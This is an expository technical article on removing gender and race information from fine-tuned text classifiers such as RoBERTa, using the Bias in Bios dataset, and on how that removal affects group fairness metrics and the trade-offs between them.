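# Scrubbing protected attributes from fine-tuned language models: effects on fairness metrics and the bias that remains

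## What scrubbing is and how group fairness is measured

Scrubbing means removing information about a protected attribute from the text a classifier learns from, or from the numerical representations it computes. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender or race, on which predictions should not unfairly depend. Text classifiers help filter college applications, screen job candidates and detect hate speech, and a classifier trained on past human decisions can reproduce the prejudices in them. The rationale for scrubbing is that the output cannot depend on a person's gender if nothing in the input reveals it.

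Scrubbing follows the same reasoning as holding orchestra auditions behind a curtain. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison and notes that orchestras commonly roll out a carpet as well, because the sound of a candidate's shoes can reveal their gender. Text can similarly reveal a protected attribute through proxies, which are words or features that predict the attribute but are not the attribute itself. Residual bias is any disadvantage linked to the attribute that remains after scrubbing.

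### From encoder to classifier

Most studies of scrubbing use an encoder, a pretrained language model that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers). The usual choices are BERT, which Google published in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same design that was trained for longer.

Pretraining needs no labels and happens before anyone has chosen a task. Developers hide some of the words in a very large collection of ordinary text and train the network to guess them from the rest. Any regularity that helps with the guess can end up in the network's weights, including grammar, facts, and habits of speech, such as which pronoun tends to follow *nurse* and which follows *surgeon*.

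To process a new text, the encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector. A stack of layers then updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. A marker at the start of the text passes through the same layers, and its final vector, $h$, usually serves as the summary of the whole text. This is the text's representation. A classification layer turns it into a label:

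$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row for each possible label, so $Wh + b$ gives one score per label. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the model predicts the most probable label.

Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of a single task. The procedure compares $\hat p$ with the correct label and adjusts $W$ and $b$, and normally all of the encoder's weights too, to make the correct label more probable. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned a RoBERTa of 120 million weights to predict a person's occupation from up to the first 128 tokens of their biography. They also trained a version with the encoder frozen, adjusting only the classification layer. A frozen encoder computes the same representations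 as before, so it still encodes whatever it did about gender after pretraining, even if the final predictions look fair.

### Where the attribute can come out

Text scrubbing, the simplest intervention, means deleting the words that reveal a protected attribute, such as names, pronouns and titles, and then fine-tuning the model on the remaining text. De-Arteaga and colleagues use the term in this sense.

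Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, intervene during training instead. They insert a small network, the Scrubber, between the encoder and the classification layer. A second classifier, the discriminator, is trained to predict the protected attribute from the Scrubber's output. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to predict the attribute better and updating the encoder, Scrubber and classification layer together. This second update keeps the task label easy to predict while making the discriminator as uncertain as possible.

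Another approach is to edit the vectors the encoder produces without changing its training. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023), Belrose and colleagues derive a formula that gives every group the same average vector while moving the individual vectors as little as possible. No linear classifier can then predict the group from the vectors any better than a constant guess would. They apply the formula to every layer of a network in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing.

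"Scrubbing" therefore covers both deleting pronouns from a web page and multiplying a vector by a matrix. Representation scrubbing, also called concept erasure, comprises adversarial training and vector editing. Text scrubbing needs a list of words, and every text that arrives after training needs the same treatment, or the input will contain pronouns again. Representation scrubbing needs no word list, but it requires knowing the gender or race associated with each training example.

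Some fairness methods do not involve scrubbing. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes post-processing, which adjusts a trained classifier's decisions, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group. Post-processing explicitly uses the protected attribute, whereas scrubbing tries to remove it.

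### One biography, before and after

De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate text scrubbing with a hypothetical biography. Its opening sentence states that Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. That sentence supplies the correct label, so they withhold it from the classifier. The rest looks like this:

| | Before scrubbing | After scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Second sentence | She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998. | graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998. |
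| Third sentence | Nancy has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes. | has years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education, and diabetes. |

The researchers scrubbed the biographies by deleting the subject's first name and eleven other words: *he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs* and *ms*. They kept *husband*, *mother* and *women*. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, list *husband* and *wife* among the terms that scrubbing removes. The "scrubbed" biographies in two papers may therefore have had different words removed.

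### The Bias in Bios dataset

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues built for their paper and that most research on scrubbing uses. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with what looks like a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational classification. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged a few (an economics professor counts as a professor) and removed duplicates. Sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 yielded 397,340 biographies in English, with a median length of 72 tokens. The researchers used 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing.

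The occupations differ widely in size, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers, and in gender balance. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) lists the share of women in each: 93% of dietitians, 91% of nurses, 49% of physicians, 15% of surgeons and 10% of rappers. Gender therefore helps a classifier predict occupation. For example, a surgeon's biography can read much like a physician's, and the word *she* in the text shifts the odds towards physician.

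Researchers don't all use exactly the same data. LabHC's public copy of *Bias in Bios* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face contains 396,189 biographies, 46.1% of them about women. Its description lists 5,557 biographies as missing, but the copy has only 1,151 fewer than the original. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but the choice of copy may change the third decimal place of a result.

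The gender label has more serious limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues took it from the pronouns in each biography. The subjects probably chose these pronouns themselves, because people commonly write their own biographies in the third person, but the researchers cannot be sure who wrote any given one. The label has only two values, and the researchers acknowledge that this erases people who fit neither. It excludes anyone whose biography uses *they*, and metrics that compare men with women cannot measure harm to those people. The subjects also differ from the workforce as a whole, because many workers have no biography online.

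Text has no marker of race as convenient as pronouns are for gender. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) estimated race from population statistics on first and last names, using only the categories white and non-white. They warned that such inference can be inaccurate and reductive.

### Gaps in error rates

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the predicted label and $A$ for the group. For a class $c$, such as surgeon, and a group $a$, three rates matter:

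$$\mathrm{TPR}_{a,c} = P(\hat Y = c \mid Y = c, A = a)$$

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{a,c} = P(\hat Y = c \mid Y \neq c, A = a)$$

$$\mathrm{Precision}_{a,c} = P(Y = c \mid \hat Y = c, A = a)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of everyone else whom it labels as surgeons. Precision is the share of people labelled as surgeons who are surgeons. The TPR gap, FPR gap and precision gap are the differences in these rates between the groups. Most papers on the biographies subtract the men's rate from the women's, so a negative gap means a lower rate for women.

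In an invented example, a classifier tries to identify the surgeons among 100 men and 100 women. Of the men, 50 are surgeons, and the classifier finds 40 of them and wrongly flags 5 other men. Of the women, 20 are surgeons, and it finds 12 of them and wrongly flags 4 other women.

| | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as surgeons, out of everyone | 45 of 100 = 45% | 16 of 100 = 16% | −29 points |
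| TPR | 40 of 50 = 80% | 12 of 20 = 60% | −20 points |
| FPR | 5 of 50 = 10% | 4 of 80 = 5% | −5 points |
| Precision | 40 of 45 = 89% | 12 of 16 = 75% | −14 points |

The gap in each row affects different people. The TPR gap affects women who are surgeons, because the classifier misses 40% of them, twice the rate for male surgeons. The FPR gap affects people who are not surgeons, among whom men are twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. The precision gap affects whoever acts on the flags. A recruiter who contacts everyone flagged will find that a quarter of the women are not surgeons, compared with a ninth of the men. Which gap is worst depends on the use. Orgad and Belinkov suggest that in a system for filtering CVs, an FPR gap might be more acceptable than a TPR gap, since a TPR gap leaves out valid candidates of one gender.

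De-Arteaga and colleagues chose the TPR gap because of what it does to an occupation that is already unbalanced. Let $\pi$ be the share of women among real surgeons. By Bayes' theorem, their share among the surgeons whom the classifier recognises is

$$P(A = \text{woman} \mid Y = \hat Y = \text{surgeon}) = \pi \cdot \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{overall}}}$$

This share is smaller than $\pi$ whenever women's TPR is below the overall TPR. In the example, women are 20 of the 70 surgeons (29%) but only 12 of the 52 recognised ones (23%). If a recruiter draws the next pool of candidates from the recognised surgeons, the following round starts with 23% women.

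### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. *Classification* reduces them to three conditions on the joint distribution of prediction, label and group. Each condition must hold for every label and every pair of groups $a$ and $b$.

Independence, or demographic parity, requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(\hat Y = c \mid A = a) = P(\hat Y = c \mid A = b)$$

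The example violates independence by 29 points. A perfect classifier would do slightly worse, because it would flag 50 men and 20 women, a difference of 30 points. Independence ignores the true labels, so a classifier can come closer to satisfying it by making mistakes. Measurements on the biographies show why it should be reported together with accuracy. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tests 16 open language models and measures the difference between the distributions of occupations predicted for men and for women, as a percentage. SmolLM2-1.7B has a gap of 13.3%, less than half the 28.3% of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but it gets only 28.7% of the occupations right, compared with 47.1% for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

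Separation, or equalised odds, compares only people who have the same true label:

$$P(\hat Y = c \mid Y = y, A = a) = P(\hat Y = c \mid Y = y, A = b)$$

With two labels, separation means equal TPR and equal FPR across groups, and the example meets neither condition. A perfect classifier satisfies separation. The usual objection is that separation treats the true label as a measure of what people deserve, when the label may result from past discrimination. This objection is weaker for a person's present occupation than for, say, a manager's rating of job performance, but it still applies.

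Sufficiency conditions the other way round, on the prediction:

$$P(Y = y \mid \hat Y = c, A = a) = P(Y = y \mid \hat Y = c, A = b)$$

Sufficiency requires a prediction to mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. With two labels, this means equal precision and an equal share of correct answers among the people the classifier does not flag. In the example, the classifier leaves 55 men unflagged, of whom 45 (82%) are not surgeons, and 84 women, of whom 76 (90%) are not. A flag is stronger evidence of being a surgeon for a man, while the absence of a flag is stronger evidence of not being one for a woman. When a label is more common in one group than in the other, a classifier that makes mistakes cannot in general satisfy both separation and sufficiency, so improving one may worsen the other.

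Orgad and colleagues turn each condition into a single score. They measure the distance between each gender's distribution and the distribution for both genders pooled, then sum the distances over genders and, where the condition requires it, over labels or predictions. For independence and separation, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. It becomes infinite if an outcome has positive probability under $p$ but zero probability under $q$. This can be a problem for sufficiency because the model sometimes never predicts a given occupation for one of the genders, so they use the Wasserstein distance there instead. This is the minimum total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. The surgeon example scores about 0.10 on independence,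 0.07 on separation and 0.23 on sufficiency. The scales differ, so the higher sufficiency score doesn't mean that the example violates sufficiency most. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same condition.

The metrics so far are all calculated from eight counts, one for each combination of gender (man or woman), occupation (surgeon or other) and prediction (flagged or not). These counts don't show what causes a gap between men and women. The classifier may have relied on the word *she*, or the women may work in specialties that it recognises poorly. Scrubbing acts on the first cause, while the metrics measure the combined effect of both.

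### One number for 28 occupations

With 28 occupations there are 28 TPR gaps, and papers condense them in several ways. A plain average is a poor choice, since a gap against women in one occupation cancels a gap against men in another. Romanov and colleagues use the root mean square, or RMS gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mathrm{Gap}_c^2}$$

Here $C$ is the set of classes. Squaring removes the signs. It also gives large gaps more weight, which the researchers intended because they care more about reducing large biases than small ones. In the example, the two classes are "surgeon" and "other". Among people who are not surgeons, the classifier correctly labels 90% of men and 95% of women, a gap of +5 points. The gap for surgeons is −20 points, so the average gap is −7.5 points and the RMS gap is 14.6 points.

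Orgad and colleagues use two further summaries. The first is the sum of the absolute gaps, 25 points in the example, which measures how differently the model treats the genders overall. For their ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, with no scrubbing, the absolute TPR gaps summed to 2.39, or about 8.5 points per occupation. The second is the Pearson correlation between an occupation's gap and the share of women in it, which was 0.76 for the same model. It measures whether the gaps follow existing imbalances, with women doing better in occupations where they are the majority and worse where they are few.

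The correlation ignores the size of the gaps. Gaps of one percentage point that line up perfectly with the share of women give a correlation of 1, as gaps of thirty points would, while large gaps scattered at random give a value near 0. The example has only two classes, with 29% women among surgeons and 62% among the others, so its correlation of 1 is uninformative because any two points lie on a straight line. The correlation also depends on the source of the shares of women. Orgad and colleagues normally take them from the training data. When they used US labour statistics instead, the TPR correlation was no longer related to the amount of gender information in the model's representations, and they concluded that correlation metrics are the less reliable kind.

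These summaries are still used for newer models, in versions that are easy to confuse. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports a TPR gap of 6.05 points between men and women for an unmodified Llama-3.1, and an RMS gap of 28.50 for the same predictions. Both numbers are valid, because averaging hides differences that squaring brings out. However, the test used a reduced version of the dataset, where chance can produce a wide gap in a rare occupation. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) averages the squared gaps without taking the square root, and subtracts the women's rate from the men's. On that scale the surgeon example scores 0.021 instead of 0.146, which makes the same classifier look much fairer.

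### The make-up of the test set

Some of these metrics change when the test set does, even if the model stays the same. Precision is the clearest case. If $p_a$ is the share of surgeons in group $a$, then

$$\mathrm{Precision}_a = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_a\, p_a}{\mathrm{TPR}_a\, p_a + \mathrm{FPR}_a (1 - p_a)}$$

Suppose someone balances the invented test set by randomly keeping 20 surgeons and 50 others of each gender. The classifier and its error rates stay the same. It now correctly identifies 16 male and 12 female surgeons, and wrongly labels 5 men and, on average, 2.5 women as surgeons. Precision is 76% for men and 83% for women. The precision gap has changed sign, and the gap in positive prediction rates has shrunk from 29 points to 9.

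The same thing happens with real biographies. Orgad and Belinkov tested one kind of RoBERTa classifier on the original test set and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. They balanced the test set by either discarding biographies (subsampling) or repeating some (oversampling).

| Metric | Original | Oversampled | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR gaps, sum | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
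| Precision gaps, correlation with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |
| Independence | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Separation | 2.27 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Sufficiency | 1.94 | 0.74 | 9.15 |

Balancing the test set hardly changes the TPR gaps, but it reverses the precision correlation. Orgad and Belinkov explain the reversal using nurses as an example. The model labels women as nurses too often. In the original data, most women it labels as nurses are nurses, so these errors reduce precision only slightly. In a balanced test set, they reduce it more. Sufficiency looks much better or much worse depending on the balancing method. Even separation falls by a factor of ten under oversampling, although oversampling barely changes how the model treats the men or the women in an occupation. The score falls because oversampling changes the pooled distribution with which it compares them.

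Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test sets, and Orgad and colleagues use subsampled ones throughout their experiments on the biographies. Balanced sets are sensible for judging what a model has learned, but a recruiter faces the unbalanced pool, and the precision gap in that pool is the one that affects real candidates. Orgad and Belinkov also recommend reporting many metrics or justifying the choice of a few, which is harder to dispute. Of the 36 papers on reducing gender bias that they reviewed, a third did not measure effects on any task, and only two reported more than three task-based metrics.

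## What theory says about removing an attribute

Working out how scrubbing affects fairness metrics requires stating exactly what was removed, because scrubbing changes a classifier's inputs and the metrics describe its predictions.

### From removal to metric

Let $H$ be the representation of a randomly chosen text. Suppose $H$ has the same distribution in every group, so that it gives no clue to anyone's gender. The classification layer computes its prediction from $H$ alone, so the predictions also have the same distribution in every group, and independence holds. Now suppose instead that $H$ has the same distribution among men and women who share a true label. The same reasoning applies within each label, and the result is separation. With $\perp$ for "is independent of" and a vertical bar for "given":

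$$H \perp A \;\Rightarrow\; \hat Y \perp A \qquad\qquad H \perp A \mid Y \;\Rightarrow\; \hat Y \perp A \mid Y$$

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, call the condition on the left marginal invariance and the one on the right class-conditional invariance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues state the class-conditional version for scrubbed biographies. If men and women in an occupation describe themselves the same way apart from names and pronouns, then deleting those words leaves texts with the same distribution for both genders, and every classifier has equal TPRs. They add that the two genders would then be equally probable given the scrubbed text, but this is true only in an occupation with as many women as men. Among surgeons, 15% of whom are women, the probability that a scrubbed biography describes a woman would be 15%, and always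 guessing "man" would be right 85% of the time.

Equal TPRs are also a weaker result than separation when there are more than two classes. *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning* (2022) treats equal TPRs in every class as equivalent to equalised odds, which is correct for two classes but not for 28 occupations. A classifier could recognise 80% of surgeons of each gender, then label the men it misses as physicians and the women it misses as nurses. Separation would fail even though the TPR gap for surgeons would be zero.

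Neither implication holds in reverse. If a representation encodes gender but the classification layer does not use it, the predictions can satisfy separation even though a probe (a separate classifier trained to predict the attribute) detects gender easily. Both implications also require the groups' whole distributions to match. LEACE matches only the groups' average vectors, so it generally meets neither condition.

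### The cost of marginal invariance

Marginal invariance, which requires a representation to contain no information about the protected attribute, conflicts with accuracy whenever a label is more common in one group. Most nurses are women, for example, so a representation with no information about gender cannot fully identify who is a nurse.

For two labels, a short argument shows how much accuracy is at stake. Let $p_a$ be the share of group $a$ that has the positive label (its base rate) and $e_a$ the share of the group that the classifier gets wrong. The share it flags can differ from $p_a$ by at most $e_a$, because each error moves the count by one person. If the classifier flags the same share of both groups, it follows that

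$$e_{\text{men}} + e_{\text{women}} \ge |p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}}|$$

In the invented example from the previous section, 50% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons, so any classifier that satisfies independence must have error rates for men and women that add up to at least 30 percentage points. The original classifier's error rates are 15% for men and 12% for women, which add up to 27 points.

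Independence also rules out separation here, unless the classifier flags surgeons and non-surgeons at the same rate. The classifier flags a share $\mathrm{TPR}\,p_a + \mathrm{FPR}(1-p_a)$ of group $a$, where $p_a$ is the proportion of surgeons in that group. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different $p_a$, these shares are equal only when TPR equals FPR.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds of invariance on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They discarded half of the positive examples in one group to widen the difference in base rates. The pattern is clearest in the results for a Dutch census dataset. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

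| | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the task | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Independence gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Precision gap | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Marginal invariance nearly closed the independence gap but multiplied the equalised odds gap by six. Results on the other datasets were mixed. The equalised odds gap grew on four of the five tabular datasets, shrank on the fifth, and roughly halved on both X-ray tasks. These results are consistent with the mathematics, which rules out a gap of zero but doesn't require the gap to grow. None of these tests used text, and no method removed the attribute completely.

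Class-conditional invariance is also more robust when the mix of people changes. If the base rate in one group shifts but the texts written by people with a given label, such as female surgeons, stay the same, $H$ keeps the same distribution within each label. Its distribution over the whole group changes, which breaks marginal invariance. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on increasingly unequal data. Under marginal invariance, the independence gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while under class-conditional invariance, the equalised odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05.

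Class-conditional invariance also has a drawback, because people with the same label can differ in ways that matter. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that is more severe in one group. Making the two groups' representations match forces the model to treat patients of different severity as alike. The same problem can arise with biographies. If female surgeons work in a different mix of specialties from male surgeons, matching the two groups' representations at least partly hides their specialties.

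### A lemma and its counterexample

Balancing the data might make marginal invariance sufficient for separation (equalised odds), since equal base rates remove the conflict with accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small recurrent networks on tweets, with race, gender and age as protected attributes. They selected the tweets so that each task label and each group made up half the data, with the groups balanced within each label. They call a representation guarded if no classifier can predict the attribute from it better than chance. In a lemma, they offer a proof that, in this setting, a classifier working from a guarded representation satisfies equalised odds.

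The proof begins correctly. A guarded representation gives independence, so the classifier flags the same share of each group. Since half of each group has the positive label, equal shares mean

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}} + \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{men}} = \mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}} + \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{women}}$$

Elazar and Goldberg then conclude that the TPRs are equal and the FPRs are equal, but this does not follow, because two sums can be equal even when their terms differ.

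The operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, provides a counterexample. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, the label is 1 for surgeons and 0 for others, and the attribute is 1 for women and 0 for men. The representation is the single number "label XOR attribute", and the classifier flags everyone whose number is 1.

| | Number of people | Representation | Flagged as surgeon? |
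|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeons | 25 | 1 | Yes |
| Other men | 25 | 0 | No |
| Female surgeons | 25 | 0 | No |
| Other women | 25 | 1 | Yes |

The classifier flags 25 of the 50 men and 25 of the 50 women. Half of the people with each number are women, so the representation alone gives no information about gender and is guarded in Elazar and Goldberg's sense. Yet the TPR is 100% for men and 0% for women, the largest gap possible. The FPR is 0% for men and 100% for women, so the TPR and FPR add up to 100% for both genders. The representation hides gender only while the occupation is unknown, and among surgeons it reveals gender perfectly.

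The lemma therefore needs another assumption. Class-conditional invariance would be enough, but it is nearly the conclusion itself. *Fair Representation* (Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli, 2021) uses a more informative assumption, that the representation determines the true label. The surgeons are then exactly the people whose $H$ falls in a certain set of values. Since $H$ has the same distribution for men and women overall, it also does within that set, and separation follows. The XOR representation fails this requirement completely, because it gives no information about occupation on its own, and the classifier is right only half the time.

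Real classifiers fall between perfect prediction and random guessing, and the equation above limits how unfair they can be. If men's TPR exceeds women's by $d$, then women's FPR must exceed men's by $d$. The classifier therefore misses at least a share $d$ of the female surgeons and wrongly labels at least a share $d$ of the other women as surgeons. Its error rate for women is at least $d$, so its overall error rate is at least $d/2$. This means that on balanced data with a guarded representation, the TPR gap is at most twice the error rate. A classifier that is right 95% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 points. Elazar and Goldberg's sentiment classifier was right 64.7% of the time after adversarial training to remove race. Their encoder still leaked race, but even a fully guarded one would have allowed a gap of up to 71 points at that accuracy.

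Shen and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind. They measure how far the groups' representations differ, $\alpha$, and how far the representation falls short of separating the labels, $\beta$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of the seven fairness measures they study is at most a constant times the larger of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with a constant that depends on the measure and the base rates. Removing the attribute well therefore helps, provided that the representation still separates the labels well.

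The XOR case also affects how researchers should check whether an attribute has been removed. A probe trained on all the texts would detect no gender information in the XOR representation, even though one trained only on the surgeons would identify every woman.

### Separation against sufficiency

Bayes' theorem links the error rates to the meaning of a prediction. Among the people in group $a$ whom the classifier flags, the odds of being a surgeon are

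$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a)}{P(Y=0 \mid \hat Y=1, A=a)} = \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_a}{\mathrm{FPR}_a}\cdot\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}$$

For people it does not flag, the first fraction becomes $(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a)/(1-\mathrm{FPR}_a)$. Separation makes the first fraction equal across groups in both cases. If the base rates are also equal, then so are the odds, and a method that achieves separation also achieves sufficiency.

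If the base rates differ, the odds differ by the same factor as the odds of the base rates. The only exception is when the fractions are zero or infinite, which happens for both kinds of prediction only if the classifier is always right or always wrong. Any other classifier that satisfies separation violates sufficiency. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) are the usual references for conflicts of this kind.

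Suppose a scrubbing method achieves perfect separation in the surgeon example by giving women the same rates as men, a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%. The classifier now finds 16 of the 20 female surgeons instead of 12, and wrongly flags 8 of the other 80 women as surgeons instead of 4.

| | Men | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Precision | 40 of 45 = 89% | 12 of 16 = 75% | 16 of 24 = 67% |
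| Not surgeons, among those not flagged | 45 of 55 = 82% | 76 of 84 = 90% | 72 of 76 = 95% |

The precision gap widens from 14 to 22 points, and the gap among people not flagged widens from 9 to 13. Female surgeons benefit because the classifier no longer misses them more often than male surgeons. But a third of the women it flags are not surgeons, so a recruiter who relies on the flags may start to discount them for women.

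A classifier can have equal TPRs and equal precision for both genders. If the classifier found 16 female surgeons and wrongly flagged only 2 other women, precision would be 89% for both genders. But the FPR for women would then be 2.5%, a quarter of the men's. A study that reports only TPR and precision gaps could therefore find that both are zero even when separation and sufficiency fail.

Marginal invariance does not solve the problem. If predictions have the same distribution in both groups (independence), and each prediction corresponds to the same distribution of true labels in both (sufficiency), then the true labels must also have the same distribution overall. When base rates differ, no classifier can satisfy both conditions, not even a perfect one. In Parikh and colleagues' experiments, marginal invariance widened the precision gap on all seven tasks, and class-conditional invariance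 widened it on six.

The conflict is slightly milder for classifiers that output probabilities. A score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the people who receive a score of 0.6 are surgeons. Parikh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates when a threshold turns them into yes-or-no labels. Those labels still differ in precision, but a given score means the same for everyone.

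### One representation for many tasks

Everything so far concerns a single task. Much of the appeal of representation scrubbing comes from a broader promise, made by Zemel and colleagues in 2013, that a trusted party can clean the data once and any classifier later trained on the result will be fair. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that this is impossible if the guarantee must cover every classifier someone could build on the representation, including one built by a person who wants to discriminate.

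Independence fails under this requirement if the population can change. For any classifier that does not give everyone the same answer, there is some pool of applicants in which it flags every member of one group and none of the other. If it flags surgeons but not accountants, for example, one such pool is made up of male surgeons and female accountants. Lechner and colleagues note that the designer of a representation cannot know in advance the mix of applicants at each bank branch or university programme.

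No representation can guarantee sufficiency when base rates differ between groups, even for one task and a fixed population. Whatever the representation, a classifier can ignore its input and flag everyone. Its precision in each group is then that group's base rate, so precision differs between groups, which violates sufficiency.

Lechner and colleagues' main theorem on separation says that if two tasks share a population and base rates differ between groups in at least one of them, no representation can both guarantee separation for every classifier on both tasks and allow perfect prediction on both. For example, the tasks might be identifying surgeons and identifying nurses. If the representation allows perfect prediction of both, someone could build a perfect nurse detector on it and use it for the surgeon task. Among people who are not surgeons, the detector would flag many more women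 than men, which violates separation. To prevent this, the surgeon and nurse labels would each have to satisfy separation when used as a prediction of the other, and Lechner and colleagues show that this requires equal base rates between groups for both tasks. They overlook one harmless exception in their proof, in which the second task is the first with its labels swapped ("surgeon" and "not a surgeon").

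How much this matters for scrubbing depends on who uses the representation. A malicious user could deliberately use a nurse detector to find surgeons, but an honest user who trains a perfect surgeon classifier on the same representation satisfies separation, as every perfect classifier does. The theorem therefore shows that scrubbing cannot protect against malicious users when the representation is rich enough for several tasks. It does not establish how unfair an honest user's imperfect classifier will be.

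Shen and colleagues reply that their bound covers any task for which the representation separates the labels well, including tasks that the representation's designers did not foresee. On other tasks, predictions may be unfair, but they would also be inaccurate, and Shen and colleagues think people are unlikely to deploy them. The reply is weaker where base rates differ, because Shen and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ cannot then both be zero, so the bound never guarantees perfect fairness. They also seem optimistic about deployment, since organisations do use mediocre classifiers.

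A simpler reply is that most scrubbing studies do not attempt a guarantee that covers every task. They choose one task, such as predicting occupations, then train on its labels and test on it. The two-task theorem therefore does not apply to them, although *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) criticises single-task testing and calls for tests on several tasks. Having the labels also makes class-conditional guarantees possible. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a method that keeps the independence gap below a chosen limit with a chosen probability. Applying the method separately to the examples with each true label limits the equalised odds gap in the same way. Lechner and colleagues agree that such results are possible, and attribute them to the designer's access to both the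 labels and the test population.

### When training and test data match

Studies of a single task usually split one dataset at random into training and test parts. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, show that this design limits what removal can achieve. They divide the input into features that the true condition causes and features that the protected attribute causes. In a biography, these might be the mention of an operating theatre and the word *she*. They then define two goals:

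- Removal is effective if it eliminates information about the attribute that ordinary training would have put into the representation.
- Removal is harmless if the representation still contains, at test time, everything in the input that helps to predict the label.

Jones and colleagues assume that ordinary training keeps the features that help predict the label and ignores the rest. Under this assumption, removal can be effective only if the attribute's features helped with prediction in the training data, and harmless only if they do not help in the test data. When the training and test data come from the same distribution, these conditions contradict each other, so marginal removal cannot be both effective and harmless.

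On a random split of Bias in Bios, then, a method that successfully removes gender should lose some information about occupation, because gender helps predict occupation. The result doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it could be too small to notice. The result also doesn't cover gaps between groups, so a method can reduce the TPR gap and still count as harmful because it loses information about occupation. Someone who wants equal treatment may accept that loss.

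For pretrained encoders, the weakest part of the argument is its assumption about ordinary training. Pretraining can leave the representation with gender information that the task doesn't need. Elazar and Goldberg found a similar problem in a sentiment classifier they trained without pretraining on balanced tweets. They could predict race (inferred from dialect and location) from its representations 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Parikh and colleagues likewise found that ordinary training encoded more about the attribute than accurate prediction required, since class-conditional removal lowered AUROC by at most 0.03. Jones and colleagues accept that removal may help when a model has too little data to learn what to ignore, but doubt that this is common for large models.

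Their experiments, with 660 training runs on medical images, agree with the theory. When training and test data matched, adversarial removal left accuracy unchanged or lowered it for both groups, on all 11 combinations of dataset and attribute. They then introduced a bias into the training data and tested on data without it. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when the bias had changed how its images looked and the attribute was easy to read from the images. It helped little when the bias was in the base rates, the case most like the gender imbalance between occupations. It is still unknown whether text behaves the same way.

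These results apply only partly to balanced test sets. If a model is trained on the original biographies and tested on a set with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, the two distributions differ, so removal can in principle be both effective and harmless. Base rates are also equal in the balanced set, so separation and sufficiency no longer conflict there, but they still conflict in the original pool. On the balanced version of the invented test set from the previous section, the improved surgeon classifier has a precision of 76% for both genders, compared with 89% for men and 67% for women in the original pool.

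## Experiments that delete gender words from biographies

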